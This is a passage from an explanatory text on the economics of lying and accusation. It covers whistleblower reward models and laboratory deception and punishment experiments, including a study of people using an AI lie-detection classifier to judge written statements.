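The test doesn't have to be perfect, but it must catch most cheats. An accuser loses 0.5 if the test misses a doped winner and gains only 0.1 if it catches one, so a doped loser will accuse only if the test catches more than five in six doped winners. The scheme still works, with a doping rate of about 11%, if the test misses 10% of doped athletes and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones.

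Accusations become much less reliable when the drug is less effective. Suppose one athlete in ten dopes, and a doped athlete beats a clean one nine times in ten. After losing, a doped athlete thinks there is a 36% chance that the winner doped, while a clean athlete puts it at 17%. The reward has to be between 1.8 and 5 times the penalty for doped losers to accuse and clean losers to stay silent, but 64% of the accusations would then be false.

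### Paid whistleblowers and courts that make mistakes

An employee who sees fraud at work usually has better information than a losing athlete, but a court still has to decide from imperfect evidence. In the United States, people who report financial misconduct can receive 10–30% of the resulting penalties if these exceed $1 million. Opponents of such rewards warn that employees will invent accusations to collect them.

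Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, work out when this would happen. A firm decides whether to break the law, and an employee who sees what it did decides whether to report the firm. The court then convicts a guilty firm with probability t and an innocent one with probability f. The employee gains R after a conviction and loses F after an acquittal.

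A true report pays if tR is greater than (1 − t)F. A false report pays if fR is greater than (1 − f)F. Employees therefore report guilty firms and leave innocent ones alone when

f ≤ F/(R + F) < t

The middle term is the share of false claims at which disputing a claim blindly breaks even in the accusation game. The accuser in that game guessed whether the claim was false, whereas the employee here knows whether it is false and guesses what the court will decide.

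With R = 4 and F = 1, the middle term is 0.2. A court that convicts 80% of guilty firms and 20% of innocent ones just deters false reports. If the reward rises to 10, a false report earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, so every employee accuses their firm.

When R = F, the condition holds for any court that is right more than half the time about both guilty and innocent firms. Equal rewards and penalties are therefore a useful starting point, but they are hard to achieve when rewards are large. If a reward is $5 million and the court convicts 20% of innocent firms, the penalty for a failed accusation must be at least $1.25 million. Few employees could pay that, which is why Buccirossi and colleagues argue for criminal penalties against people who invent evidence. If the court convicted only 1% of innocent firms, a penalty of about $50,000 would be enough.

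False reports weaken deterrence in the same way careless arrests do. Suppose a convicted firm pays 10, and the court convicts 80% of the guilty firms reported to it and 20% of the innocent ones. If employees never report, a firm commits fraud for any gain. If they report only real fraud, it does so only for a gain of more than 8. If they report every firm, an honest firm also expects to lose 2, so any gain of more than 6 makes fraud worthwhile.

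Courts can demand stronger evidence when accusers are paid, but this also reduces correct convictions. Suppose a stricter standard of proof lowers t from 80% to 55% and f from 20% to 5%. If F is twice R, the middle term is 2/3, so employees who would have reported real fraud under the old standard now stay silent. A looser standard, with t at 95% and f at 45%, would encourage false reports if F were half of R. Only greater accuracy, which raises t and lowers f, reduces both dangers.

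### Retaliation, second trials and bribes

Firms often punish employees who report them, for instance by blocking promotions. Suppose retaliation lowers the employee's payoff by 2, whatever the verdict. With F = 1 and the 80/20 court, the reward has to be more than 2.75 to bring out true reports, compared with 0.25 if firms could not retaliate. The highest reward that doesn't attract false reports also rises, from 4 to 14, because innocent firms in this model retaliate as harshly as guilty ones. If innocent firms did not retaliate, that limit would stay at 4, and the reward would have to fall in the narrow range between 2.75 and 4.

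An acquittal does not prove that the employee lied, so Buccirossi and colleagues add a second trial, in which a court decides whether the employee invented the evidence. Suppose this court convicts 70% of employees who invented evidence and 10% of honest ones, and the penalty is 10. Without retaliation, any reward between 1 and 7 then separates true reports from false ones, as long as the first court is right more than half the time about both guilty and innocent firms. After an acquittal, an honest employee with a weak case faces an expected loss of 1, instead of the 10 they would lose if every failed accusation were penalised.

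A guilty firm can also bribe the employee to stay silent. With R = F and t = 0.8, a true report on average earns the employee 0.6R and costs the firm 0.8 times its own penalty. The firm can therefore outbid the reward unless R is at least a third larger than that penalty. Schemes that pay out 30% of penalties fall far short of this. Bribery is easier if employees have to report fraud inside the company first, so Buccirossi and colleagues argue against making this a condition for rewards. Their model assumes that bribed employees stay silent, although in practice some might take the bribe and report the firm later.

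The American evidence is only partly encouraging. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales in which employees exposed 41% of fraud cases in industries where they could claim rewards and 14% elsewhere. The comparison counts frauds that came to light, so it doesn't show how many innocent firms faced accusations. Buccirossi and colleagues say that false reports do not seem to have been a major problem, but much of the praise they cite for the schemes comes from the agencies that run them.

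### How far to believe an accusation

In these models, the court's accuracy does not depend on who accuses or why. But a court with little other evidence has to judge the accusation itself, and the accusation's credibility depends on how much more often people accuse the guilty than the innocent.

Suppose 50 firms in 1,000 commit fraud, and each firm has one employee who would know. In guilty firms, 60% of these employees report the fraud, while in innocent firms 2% make a false report because of a grudge. The court then hears 30 true accusations and 19 false ones, so 61% of accusations are true. If retaliation silences half of the honest reporters but none of those with a grudge, the share falls to 44%. If rewards are so high that all of these employees accuse their firms, it falls to 5%, the same as the share of all firms that commit fraud.

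A second accuser can make accusations much more reliable. If every firm has two such employees who decide independently, both will accuse in 18 guilty firms and in fewer than one innocent firm, so a double accusation is true with probability 98%. But a court that pays only for accusations with a second witness gives employees a reason to find a partner. If pairs of employees in 1% of innocent firms agreed to lie together, the probability would fall to about 65%, hardly better than for a single accuser.

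## Experiments with people as senders

In the accusation game, the owner of a faulty car lies whenever lying earns more than admitting the fault. Many people don't behave like this, even when a lie would go unpunished. Economists often study how people's behavior differs from the model's with a deception game, in which the sender knows how much each of two options would pay both players and recommends one to a receiver who doesn't know.

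### One's own gain and the other's loss

Much of this research builds on *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005). In its experiment, the sender saw what each player would earn under two options, A and B, and told the receiver that one of them would earn the receiver more. The receiver then chose an option without seeing any payments. A was always better for the receiver and B for the sender, so saying that B would earn the receiver more was a lie. Gneezy varied the payments across three treatments, each with 75 pairs of players. He also let other participants choose between the same options without sending a message.

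| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | Chose B when deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

About 78% of receivers followed the recommendation, so a lie earned the sender on average about $0.56 more than the truth in the first two treatments and $5.60 more in the third. A sender who cared only about money and expected receivers to follow it at this rate would have lied every time.

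The senders took into account both their own gain and the receiver's loss. When the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10 and the sender's gain stayed at $1, lying fell from 36% to 17%. When the sender's gain rose to $10 as well, lying went up to 52%.

Some honest senders may have wanted the receiver to have the money. The last column allows for this. Generosity can't explain all of the honesty, because in the third treatment 90% of people took the $15 when they could do so openly, but only 52% of senders were willing to lie for it.

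Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I Lie to You?*, proposed a simpler interpretation of these numbers. Dividing the lying rate by the share of people who wanted option B gives 55%, 40% and 58% for the three treatments. With 75 senders in each, the differences could be due to chance. The results are consistent with two fixed types of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the outcome. On this view, the payments change how many people want B but not the share of them who would lie to get it. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, rejected this division because they found that the same person's commitment to the truth varies with the situation.

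Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, attribute the results to guilt. In their account, a sender dislikes leaving the receiver with less than the receiver expected, so a lie that costs the receiver $10 feels worse than one that costs $1. This explanation doesn't require senders to dislike lying itself, but it depends on what senders thought the receivers expected, which is hard to determine when the receivers had never seen the payments.

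In the mixed equilibrium, a larger gain for the sender doesn't lead to more lying because the receiver knows what the sender stands to gain and becomes more suspicious as the gain grows. Gneezy's receivers couldn't do this, so a larger gain gave senders more reason to lie, and his results don't contradict the equilibrium.

### Lies that help the listener

If people avoid lies only because lies hurt someone, they should be willing to tell one that benefits everybody. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2011) tested this with the die game described earlier, in which payments depend on whether the receiver guesses the number correctly. A selfish sender who expects to be believed should always tell a Pareto white lie, which helps both players, and never an altruistic white lie, which helps the receiver at the sender's expense.

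People departed from both predictions. A large fraction refused to tell even a Pareto white lie, which Erat and Gneezy attribute to a pure aversion to lying. A smaller but noticeable fraction told altruistic lies that cost them money.

Not every study has reproduced the first finding. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, a review of such experiments, lists sender-receiver studies by Cappelen and colleagues, who also found that people avoid these lies, and by Lightle, who did not.

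The die game also allows a different explanation for telling the truth. With a Pareto white lie, both players earn more if the receiver guesses wrong. If the sender is sure that the receiver will disbelieve the message and pick one of the other five numbers, the truth guarantees a wrong guess, while a lie leaves a one-in-five chance of a right one. This sender tells the truth to get the higher payoff. A purely selfish sender who calculates correctly would do so only if the chance of being believed is below one in six, but a sender who expects distrust may not work this out.

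### Telling the truth in order to deceive

Matthias Sutter (2009) raised the same objection to Gneezy's game in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*. With two options, a receiver who rejects the recommendation must take the other one. A sender who expects the receiver to reject it can therefore get option B by truthfully recommending A. An experimenter who counts only false messages would record this sender as honest.

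Sutter asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. He classed a true message as deceptive if the sender chose it expecting the receiver not to follow it, and he found a good deal of such deception. The percentages of Gneezy's senders who told the truth (64%, 83% and 48%) are therefore upper limits on how many were trying to be honest.

A sender who is asked about expectations just after lying, or after giving up money by not lying, may report whatever belief makes the choice look sensible. Later experimenters have asked before the sender chooses and paid for accurate answers. *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication* (Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner, 2017) does both.

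Another solution is to remove the receiver. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. With no receiver, participants had nothing to gain from telling the truth in the hope of being disbelieved. The experimenters couldn't identify individual liars but could compare the reports with the one-in-six frequencies of a fair die. Purely selfish participants would all have reported the best-paid number. Fischbacher and Heusi estimate that 39% were honest, only about a fifth lied to get the highest payment, and another fifth lied but claimed less than the maximum.

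People in the last group may have wanted some of the money without looking like cheats. The accusation game has no such group, since a seller there either claims the car is sound or admits the fault.

### A fine for lying, and a way round it

Khalmetski and colleagues studied what happens when lying carries a penalty but pretending not to know does not. Their 282 participants played as financial advisers and investors over ten rounds, with changing partners. An investment was good or bad with equal probability, and the adviser learned which in 60% of cases. The payoffs, in experimental points worth about 8 euro cents each, were:

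| | Adviser | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, good state | 11 | 12 |
| Invests, bad state | 11 | 3 |
| Does not invest | 8 | 6 |

An adviser who knew nothing could only say "don't know". Informed advisers had to say "good" or "bad" in half of the groups, but could also falsely say "don't know" in the other half. Some groups in each half had an automatic fine of 1 point for misreporting the state, which applied only if the investor went ahead. The fine never applied to "don't know", because nobody could prove what an adviser had known.

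When the investment was good, informed advisers said so 99% of the time. When it was bad, they chose as follows:

| | Lied outright | Said "don't know" | Told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, no fine | 70% | – | 30% |
| Two messages, fine | 50% | – | 50% |
| Three messages, no fine | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| Three messages, fine | 49% | 27% | 24% |

The fine raised truth-telling by 20 percentage points when advisers had only two messages to choose from, but did not raise it when they could also claim ignorance. In that case, outright lying fell by about 13 points, although this drop was only weakly significant, and evasion rose by about 15 points.

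Purely selfish advisers would never have admitted that an investment was bad, because a successful lie gained them 3 points, or 2 after the fine. The honest answers are also hard to explain as Sutter's kind of deception. With three messages, investors went ahead less than 4% of the time after hearing "bad", so an adviser had little hope of selling a bad investment by telling the truth about it.

Evasion is different because selfish people would use it too. If everyone cared only about money and was neutral about risk, the fine would lead two in three advisers with bad news to say "don't know" and the rest to lie outright. Investors would go ahead after two in three "don't know" messages, making evasion worth 2 points on average, the same as an outright lie after subtracting the fine. In the experiment, investors went ahead after only 39% of "don't know" messages, so evasion was worth about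 1.2 points, compared with about 1.9 for an outright lie.

The advisers largely foresaw this. Judging by their stated beliefs, four in five of those who evaded would have expected to earn more from an outright lie. Khalmetski and colleagues conclude that people find evasion psychologically easier than lying outright. They later showed the game to 160 students, 147 of whom considered the messages lies. Of these, 68% judged the outright lie worse, and 15% the evasive one. These ratings only loosely support the explanation, because the students had no money at stake.

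The fine also hurt advisers who really were ignorant. Under the fine, investors who were told "don't know" invested 74% of the time when the message was always honest, but 39% of the time when informed advisers could use it too. They were probably too suspicious. At the observed rates of evasion, about 42% of the investments that drew a "don't know" were good, and a risk-neutral investor would have broken even if one in three were good.

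The effect weakened with experience. In the last five rounds, evasion under the fine fell from 31% to 23%. Truth-telling in those rounds was 25% with the fine and 18% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A higher penalty L did not reduce lying in Tsebelis's kind of game because accusers responded by accusing less. This fine could reduce lying with two messages because it was automatic and did not depend on an accuser. With three messages it failed because senders could falsely claim ignorance instead. Similarly, a penalty for saying "no problems" does little if the used-car seller can say "not that I know of" and nobody can prove otherwise. Khalmetski and colleagues suggest requiring explicit statements, or setting standards of expertise high enough that a professional's claim of ignorance is no longer believable.

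### Saving the lie for the period that matters

A sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly can also build trust by telling the truth. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) had pairs in Paris play 20 periods in which the sender reported whether a number was 0 or 1. The receiver answered with any number from 0 to 1, and an answer closer to the truth earned the receiver more and the human sender less. After each period, the receiver found out whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

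One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. A human sender could pass for a computer until the receiver saw a lie. After a single lie, the receiver knew that the sender was human and could do no better than answer 0.5.

An obvious strategy for senders is to tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth period, but if too many used it, receivers would learn to expect a lie then. In the equilibrium for selfish, fully rational players, about 15% of human senders follow this pattern, and it earns them no more than the other strategies in use. In the 300 games of the main treatment, 27.5% of human senders did, and they earned an average of 362 points over the first five periods, compared with 297 for senders who lied earlier.

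The receivers made this possible. After four true messages, a receiver was slightly more likely to be facing a human about to lie than a computer. Yet receivers answered as if the chance of a lie were a little under 30%. Ettinger and Jehiel suspect that many of them reasoned from a general statistic. The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lie about half the time. Someone who assumes that this applies equally to every period will calculate as follows:

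probability of a human after four truths = (0.8 × 1/16) / (0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2) = 0.2

A human then lies half the time, so the chance of a lie in the fifth period appears to be only 0.1. A sender facing such a receiver earns about 441 points by waiting and 236 by lying immediately.

Of the 125 receivers who had seen four true messages and no lie, 59% trusted the sender more with each period, including the fifth. Another 24% grew more trusting at first but became wary in the fifth. Over the five periods, the wary receivers averaged 701 points and the trusting ones 627. The trusting receivers would have earned more, 675 points, by ignoring every message and always answering 0.5.

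Ettinger and Jehiel can reproduce most of this by assuming that a quarter of players on each side are rational and the rest reason in this coarse way. They chose the proportion to fit the main treatment, so the variants are a better test:

| Variant | Waited, then lied in period 5 | Prediction for rational players |
|---|---|---|
| Main treatment | 27.5% | 15% |
| One sender in ten a computer | 25% | 7.5% |
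| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% |
| Game ends after period 5 | 5% | 15% |

The second row fits their explanation better than the standard one. In the third, the standard prediction is nearly exact for the frequency, but waiting still earned far more than lying early (675 points against 403), contrary to the standard theory. Neither theory explains the last row. Rational senders should behave the same whether or not less important periods follow, but when the game stopped at the key period, hardly anyone saved the lie for it. Ettinger and Jehiel admit that they have no good explanation for this.

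Experience helped receivers mainly when they knew that human senders wanted them to be wrong. In that variant, senders who waited to lie earned 386 points in the first two games and 285 in the last three, which was no better than lying earlier. In the main treatment, receivers who had already been tricked this way were more likely to become wary, but receivers did not clearly improve overall.

The main treatment can't show whether people dislike lying, because a rule made senders lie in about half of the periods. When Ettinger and Jehiel removed this rule, senders still lied 46% of the time, close to the 50% that theory predicts for a game of pure conflict. They showed almost none of the reluctance to lie that Gneezy found. Ettinger and Jehiel think this is because one player's gain was always the other's loss, although Gneezy's players had opposed interests too.

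### Small sums and strangers

The lie in the investment experiment was worth about 25 euro cents and the fine about 8. Hiding a $3,000 repair is a much bigger temptation and does much more harm. Gneezy's results suggest that the temptation makes lying more likely and the harm makes it less likely. Larger gains may not always increase lying, however. *Incentives and cheating* reports no increase in cheating as payments rose when people reported a private outcome, and suggests that the deception game may differ because its rules openly offer lying as an option. Senders may therefore treat a lie as a legitimate move and be less honest in the laboratory than elsewhere.

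Making senders choose from fixed messages may also exaggerate the share of lies that are outright rather than evasive. Lundquist and colleagues (2009), in *The aversion to lying*, found the fewest lies when people wrote their own messages. Khalmetski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which whether the wording was fixed or free affected the rate of outright lies but not the rate of evasive ones.

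Strangers in a laboratory have no reputation to protect, unlike a seller with regular customers, and this probably makes them more willing to lie. But they also know that researchers are studying them, which probably makes them less willing. When Fischbacher and Heusi used a double-blind procedure, which hid individual reports from the experimenters as well, lying increased only slightly.

Experimenters also assign the role of sender at random, whereas people choose to become car dealers or financial advisers. Khalmetski and colleagues cite research by Egan and others that found that 7% of registered American financial advisers had been disciplined for misconduct between 2005 and 2015, with a median settlement of $40,000. Many of those who lost their jobs soon found work in the same industry. These figures include only detected misconduct, so they don't measure how often advisers lie, but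 they suggest that a market doesn't necessarily remove the people most willing to lie.

Finally, none of these senders faced an opponent who could dispute their claims. With such an opponent, the honesty of some senders would be less reassuring, because in the accusation game honest senders lead accusers to tolerate more lying from the others.

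## Experiments with people as accusers

Most people don't accuse a stranger of lying when given the chance, even if there is no fine for a wrong accusation. They accuse much more readily when a machine labels a claim false or when they can see the truth themselves.

### A lie detector for sale

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023), in *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, studied accusers who had only a short text as evidence. They first asked 986 people to describe a leisure activity they were planning, and then to write a false description of something they did not intend to do. Each writer earned £2 if a later reader believed the false description. Removing poor texts left 1,536 statements, half of them lies.

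Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. A correct judgement earned the judge £0.50. The judges knew that an accusation cost the author £2 and that half of all the statements were lies.

Accusers paid no fine for being wrong. Judges missed the 50p they would have earned for being right, whether they had accused an honest author or believed a liar. In the terms of the accusation game, R and F were both 50p, so a blind dispute breaks even when half of all claims are false. Half were false here, so a judge who couldn't tell true statements from false ones could expect 25p whether they accused or not.

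Only 19% of judges accused when they had no help. Since money gave them no reason to prefer either answer, something else must have tipped them towards belief. One candidate is the author's £2. Suppose a judge thinks the statement is a lie with probability π, and cares about each pound the author loses as much as about w pounds of their own. The judge then accuses only if

0.50 × (2π − 1) > 2w

At π = 1/2 the left side is zero, so any concern for the author prevents an accusation. A judge certain of a lie would stay silent only if w were above 0.25. The 19% is therefore evidence of some reluctance, but not of strong reluctance, and people might accuse far more often if a correct accusation earned them £50.

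Von Schenk and colleagues attribute the judges' restraint to the harm that false accusations do, combined with people's poor ability to spot lies. The judges may also have believed most of the statements they read, which would have made accusations just as rare even if the judges weren't worried about harming anyone.

Some judges could also use an AI lie detector. The researchers had trained BERT, a language model from Google, on the statements, and it classified 67% of them correctly. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements. There were four treatments with 510 judges in each. One group had no AI, another saw its prediction automatically, and a third could buy the prediction for 5p. The fourth could ask to buy it, but the researchers told everyone who asked that it was unavailable and refunded the 5p. The published percentages imply these counts:

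| | Accusations | Correct | False | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 98 | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| AI requested but unavailable | 118 | 55 | 63 | 48% |
| AI for sale | 162 | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| AI shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 | 56% |

Without the AI, judges accused more authors who were honest than authors who lied, although the difference could be due to chance. Their accusations were about as informative as random guesses.

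Of the judges who could buy a prediction, 31% did. A selfish judge who knew how accurate the AI was would have bought one, because following the prediction raises the chance of being right from 50% to 67%, which is worth about 8p. Judges were more likely to want the prediction if they thought the AI was better than an average person or than themselves, and less likely if they expected it to make many false accusations.

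Judges who bought an AI prediction accused 58% of the time. When the AI predicted a lie, 85% of them accused, compared with 6% when it predicted a truthful statement. Judges who didn't buy a prediction accused 20% of the time, the same rate as judges who had no AI.

Most of the increase in the accusation rate to 58% seems to come from the prediction itself, rather than from people who buy a lie detector being more eager to accuse. In the treatment where the prediction was unavailable, judges who asked for it accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who never asked, and the difference was not statistically significant.

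The 58% also depends on this particular AI, which classified 64% of all statements as lies when only half were. The same buyers would have made fewer accusations if the AI had classified fewer statements as lies.

When every judge saw an AI prediction, 40% made an accusation if the prediction was "lie" and 13% if it was "truth". Statements predicted to be lies were lies 63% of the time, so accusing earned 13p more on average than believing them. By the formula above, a judge who knew this would still have believed the statement, giving up the 13p, if w were more than about 0.07. Many judges may also have distrusted the AI.

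Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that, among judges who saw the prediction automatically, the 70% who would not have bought it ignored it. This fits the accusation rates well. If 30% of judges behaved like buyers and the rest accused 20% of the time regardless, about 39% would accuse after a prediction of "lie". The explanation also implies that judges who saw the prediction automatically should have been right as often as those who could buy it. The gap between 56% and 51% accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, so the explanation may still be correct.

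They also suggest that a lie detector lets accusers shift responsibility onto a machine. The evidence for this is weak. Judges who said they would feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to want the AI. Buyers also followed 94% of its "truth" predictions, even though they needed no excuse to believe a stranger. They may simply have treated the prediction as information.

In a simulation based on these results, judges accuse more than half of all authors once 90% of judges use the AI. But the simulation assumes that the authors' behaviour stays the same. The researchers had told the authors when to lie, so the experiment cannot show whether people would write fewer lies if readers had a detector.

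### Punishing on uncertain evidence

The penalty for an accused author was always £2. *Extreme (and non-extreme) punishments in sender-receiver games with judicial error* (2023) varied the penalty and made the receiver pay to impose it.

In this experiment, 102 students in Taiwan played a small version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The state was 1, 3 or 5, and the sender reported one of these numbers. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 5 and earned most by matching the state. In about four out of five rounds, the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number 2 above the state. The sender earned 53 points more from that choice than from an accurate one.

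After 30 rounds of this, the students played 30 more in which receivers could punish. After choosing, the receiver saw a noisy signal of the state. A state of 3 or 5 could appear lower than it was but never higher. Exaggerated reports therefore always looked exaggerated, but at an error rate of 20%, one in five honest reports of 3 or 5 did too.

The harshest punishment took everything the sender had earned unless the sender correctly guessed a die roll. The receiver gave up 10 points from each of the 30 rounds to impose it. The experimenters treat this penalty as 1,350 points, 75 times the mild one. The last column multiplies the sender's loss by the punishment rate, adjusted for the chance of guessing the die roll.

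| Punishment and error rate | Receiver pays | Sender loses | Apparent lies punished | Average loss per apparent lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, 20% | 4 | 18 | 25% | 4.5 |
| Strong, 20% | 12 | 54 | 12% | 6.5 |
| Extreme, 20% | 300 | 1,350 | 3% | 34 |
| Extreme, 5% | 300 | 1,350 | 5% | 56 |

Receivers sometimes punished, although a selfish receiver never would, because punishing loses the receiver points and earns none back. They punished in only 4 of the 553 rounds where the report matched the signal, but 7% of the time when the report was 2 above the signal and 24% of the time when it was 4 above.

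Receivers punished less often as the penalty grew harsher. The experimenters conclude that people worry more about punishing an innocent sender severely than about letting a liar off lightly. But the receiver's cost of punishing also rose with the penalty, from 4 points to 300, so receivers may also have been saving their own money. If fear of a mistake had been the main reason, cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% should have made a large difference, but it raised the punishment rate only from 3% to 5%.

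The possibility of punishment made receivers more trusting. The correlation between the sender's report and the receiver's choice rose from 0.53 to 0.66 in rounds where the sender had a reason to exaggerate. Receivers' choices also became more accurate, as measured by their correlation with the true state, which rose from 0.33 to 0.46. Receivers had been too suspicious in the first half, much like the investors in Khalmetski and colleagues' experiment who heard "don't know".

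The senders lied in about half of these rounds with or without punishment, and their lies were about the same size on average. The receivers thus gained from trusting reports that were no more honest than before. However, the rounds with punishment always came second, so some of the extra trust may have come from experience with the game.

The one exception was the treatment with the extreme penalty and the 5% error rate, where lying fell by about 7 percentage points. It was also the only treatment in which the average loss for an apparent lie, 56 points, exceeded the most a sender could gain from one. This comparison is rough, because receivers used the extreme penalty so rarely that a few decisions could change the rate a lot.

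The milder penalties may even have backfired. The average lie was about 5% larger under the mild penalty and 14% larger under the strong one than with no punishment. The experimenters call this a backlash, but senders may also have told bigger lies because they noticed that receivers were trusting them more.

Receivers punished honest senders 14 times. In seven of these cases, the sender had a reason to exaggerate in the next round, and six of the seven did (86%, compared with an average of 74% in such situations). The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, and the effect appeared in only some statistical models. If the effect is real, a false accusation harms the next receiver as well as the accused, because the next receiver gets a less honest report.

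At the end, 71% of the participants said they would rather play the game without punishment. Most of them chose the version in which they had earned more.

### Why buyers lie when lying doesn't pay

Under Moore and Repullo's rules, the seller can see the value of the good and so can tell who is lying. Aghion and colleagues tested those rules with 348 students in Melbourne, using the payoffs described earlier and a fine of 25 points, or A$2.50. The students kept their roles but changed partners every round. Each session had ten rounds in which both players knew the value and ten in which they had imperfect signals of it.

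When the buyer and seller both knew the value, the accusers behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93% of lies, but only 5% of honest "low" announcements and 4% of honest "high" ones. Buyers who had lied accepted the counter-offer more than 90% of the time, while honest buyers rejected it.

When the good was worth 70, buyers announced "low" 31% of the time, even though lying earned them less than honesty. At the observed challenge rates, an honest buyer earned 35 − 60 × 0.04, or about 32.5 points, and a liar earned 60 − 40 × 0.93, or about 23, a difference of around 10 points per lie. The rate of lying fell with experience but levelled off at about 25%. In the last five rounds, 61% of buyers never lied and 17% always did.

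Fear of false challenges seems to explain much of this. In a further experiment with 90 people, Aghion and colleagues rewarded buyers for stating accurately how likely they thought a challenge was:

| If the good is worth 70 and the buyer announces | Buyers' average belief | Actual rate of challenge |
|---|---|---|
| "high" (honest) | 30% | 9% |
| "low" (a lie) | 59% | 85% |

If buyers' average beliefs were correct, they would earn about 17 points by telling the truth and about 36 by lying. At the actual rates, they would earn about 30 by telling the truth and 26 by lying. Buyers overestimated the danger of telling the truth and underestimated the danger of lying, and both errors made lying look better than it was.

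In 73% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their own stated beliefs implied that a lie would have earned them more. Aghion and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty came from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the rules. The fines were supposed to keep buyers honest even without that preference, but without it there would probably have been many more lies.

Buyers could also get stuck in a mistaken belief, because a buyer who lies in every round never sees how sellers treat an honest "high". About 27% of buyers lied in at least 90% of rounds, including all of the last ten, and they told 64% of all the lies. Sellers challenged these buyers, as the buyers expected, and the buyers accepted the counter-offer, so their experience gave them no reason to change.

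Four sessions with 82 new participants tested whether the fear was causing the lies by barring sellers from challenging "high". Sellers had rarely challenged it, and a selfish seller never would, so in theory the ban should have changed nothing. But in sessions where buyers already had ten rounds of experience, lying fell to 7%.

This test is stronger than the stated beliefs, because buyers who had already decided to lie might report fears that justified lying. The solution works here because only the buyer has a reason to misreport, and only in one direction. If a sender could gain by either overstating or understating, protecting one of those claims from challenge would also protect a lie.

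### When neither side is quite sure

Aghion and colleagues also gave buyers and sellers separate signals that were correct 90% or 95% of the time. A lie now meant announcing "low" after a high signal, and a false challenge meant disputing "low" after a low signal.

| Signals correct | Buyers who lied | Lies challenged | False challenges to "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 93% | 5% |
| 95% | 46% | 85% | 21% |
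| 90% | 52% | 89% | 19% |

Lying increased even though sellers still challenged most lies. Buyers had become more optimistic that a lie would go unchallenged, and the share who thought sellers would always challenge one fell from 42% to 25%. The share who thought sellers would never challenge an honest "high" also fell, from 48% to 36%.

False challenges increased because, as the theory predicts, they made honest buyers doubt their own signals. When both players knew the value, buyers who honestly announced "low" accepted only 2% of counter-offers. With imperfect signals, they accepted about 30%. A false challenge earned the seller 50 points if the buyer accepted the counter-offer, compared with 10 for letting the claim stand, but at a 30% acceptance rate it lost the seller 2.5 points on average.

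Lying was about as common with signals that were correct 99% of the time as with signals that were correct 95% of the time. False challenges were less common, at 10%. Banning challenges to "high" helped here too, but experienced buyers still lied in 27% of cases when signals were correct 90% of the time.

### Fines that provoke revenge

A challenge works only if a lying buyer then accepts the counter-offer. Aghion and colleagues had made it expensive to reject that offer out of anger. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a version in which doing so cost much less.

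Sellers in this version first chose how much effort to put into the good. High effort cost 120 points and made the good worth 260 to the buyer, while low effort cost 30 and made it worth 120. The buyer then announced a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, and a higher announcement meant a higher price. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer was fined 250 points and offered the good at 5 points above the announced value. As in Moore and Repullo's rules, the seller received the fine if the buyer accepted this offer and paid 250 points if the buyer refused.

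In theory, every seller makes a high effort, every buyer announces 260, and both earn 70. In practice, buyers usually announced a little less than the true value. Suppose a buyer says "240" when the good is worth 260. If the seller lets it pass, the price is 175 instead of 190. If the seller challenges, the results are as follows, leaving out the cost of effort:

| After a challenge to "240" | Buyer | Seller |
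|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts | −235 | 495 |
| Buyer rejects | −250 | −250 |

A buyer who rejects the counter-offer gives up 15 points and makes the seller lose 745. Revenge therefore requires the buyer to give up 2% of what the seller loses, compared with 60% in the other experiment. Buyers rejected about 80% of counter-offers.

A seller who lets "240" pass gets 175 points. Compared with that, a challenge gains 320 points if the buyer accepts and loses 425 if the buyer rejects, so the seller needs buyers to accept 57% of the time to break even. At an acceptance rate of 20%, each challenge would lose about 276 points on average. Sellers therefore often let small lies pass, so small lies were safe to tell.

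Mistakes alone cannot explain the rejections. A buyer making random errors would also have accepted many bad counter-offers, but Fehr and colleagues did not find this. They had surveyed participants two weeks earlier about how they respond to unkind acts. Buyers who were more inclined to retaliate told more small lies, presumably because they expected sellers to be afraid to challenge them.

A larger fine should make lying less attractive, and in theory any fine above 85 points would have been enough to deter it. But the buyer pays the fine as soon as the seller challenges, so it can also anger the buyer. In the accusation game, an arbitrator could impose a heavy penalty L without the liar's cooperation. Here the liar's response decides whether the accuser receives a reward or a fine, so a penalty that angers the liar also puts the accuser at risk.

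Fehr and colleagues tried two changes. In one, they lowered the price that followed an honest announcement, which gave buyers a stronger reason to tell the truth. Buyers told fewer small lies and sellers challenged more of them, but buyers still rejected many counter-offers. Some buyers even announced more than the good was worth because they feared that sellers would challenge a truthful announcement.

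The other change was a much smaller fine. Buyers still rejected 65% of counter-offers after small lies, and only 34.5% of announcements were true. Many buyers now announced a very low value, waited for the challenge and accepted the counter-offer. This made sense for a buyer who expected to be challenged anyway, since a lower announcement led to a lower counter-offer and the fine was small enough to bear.

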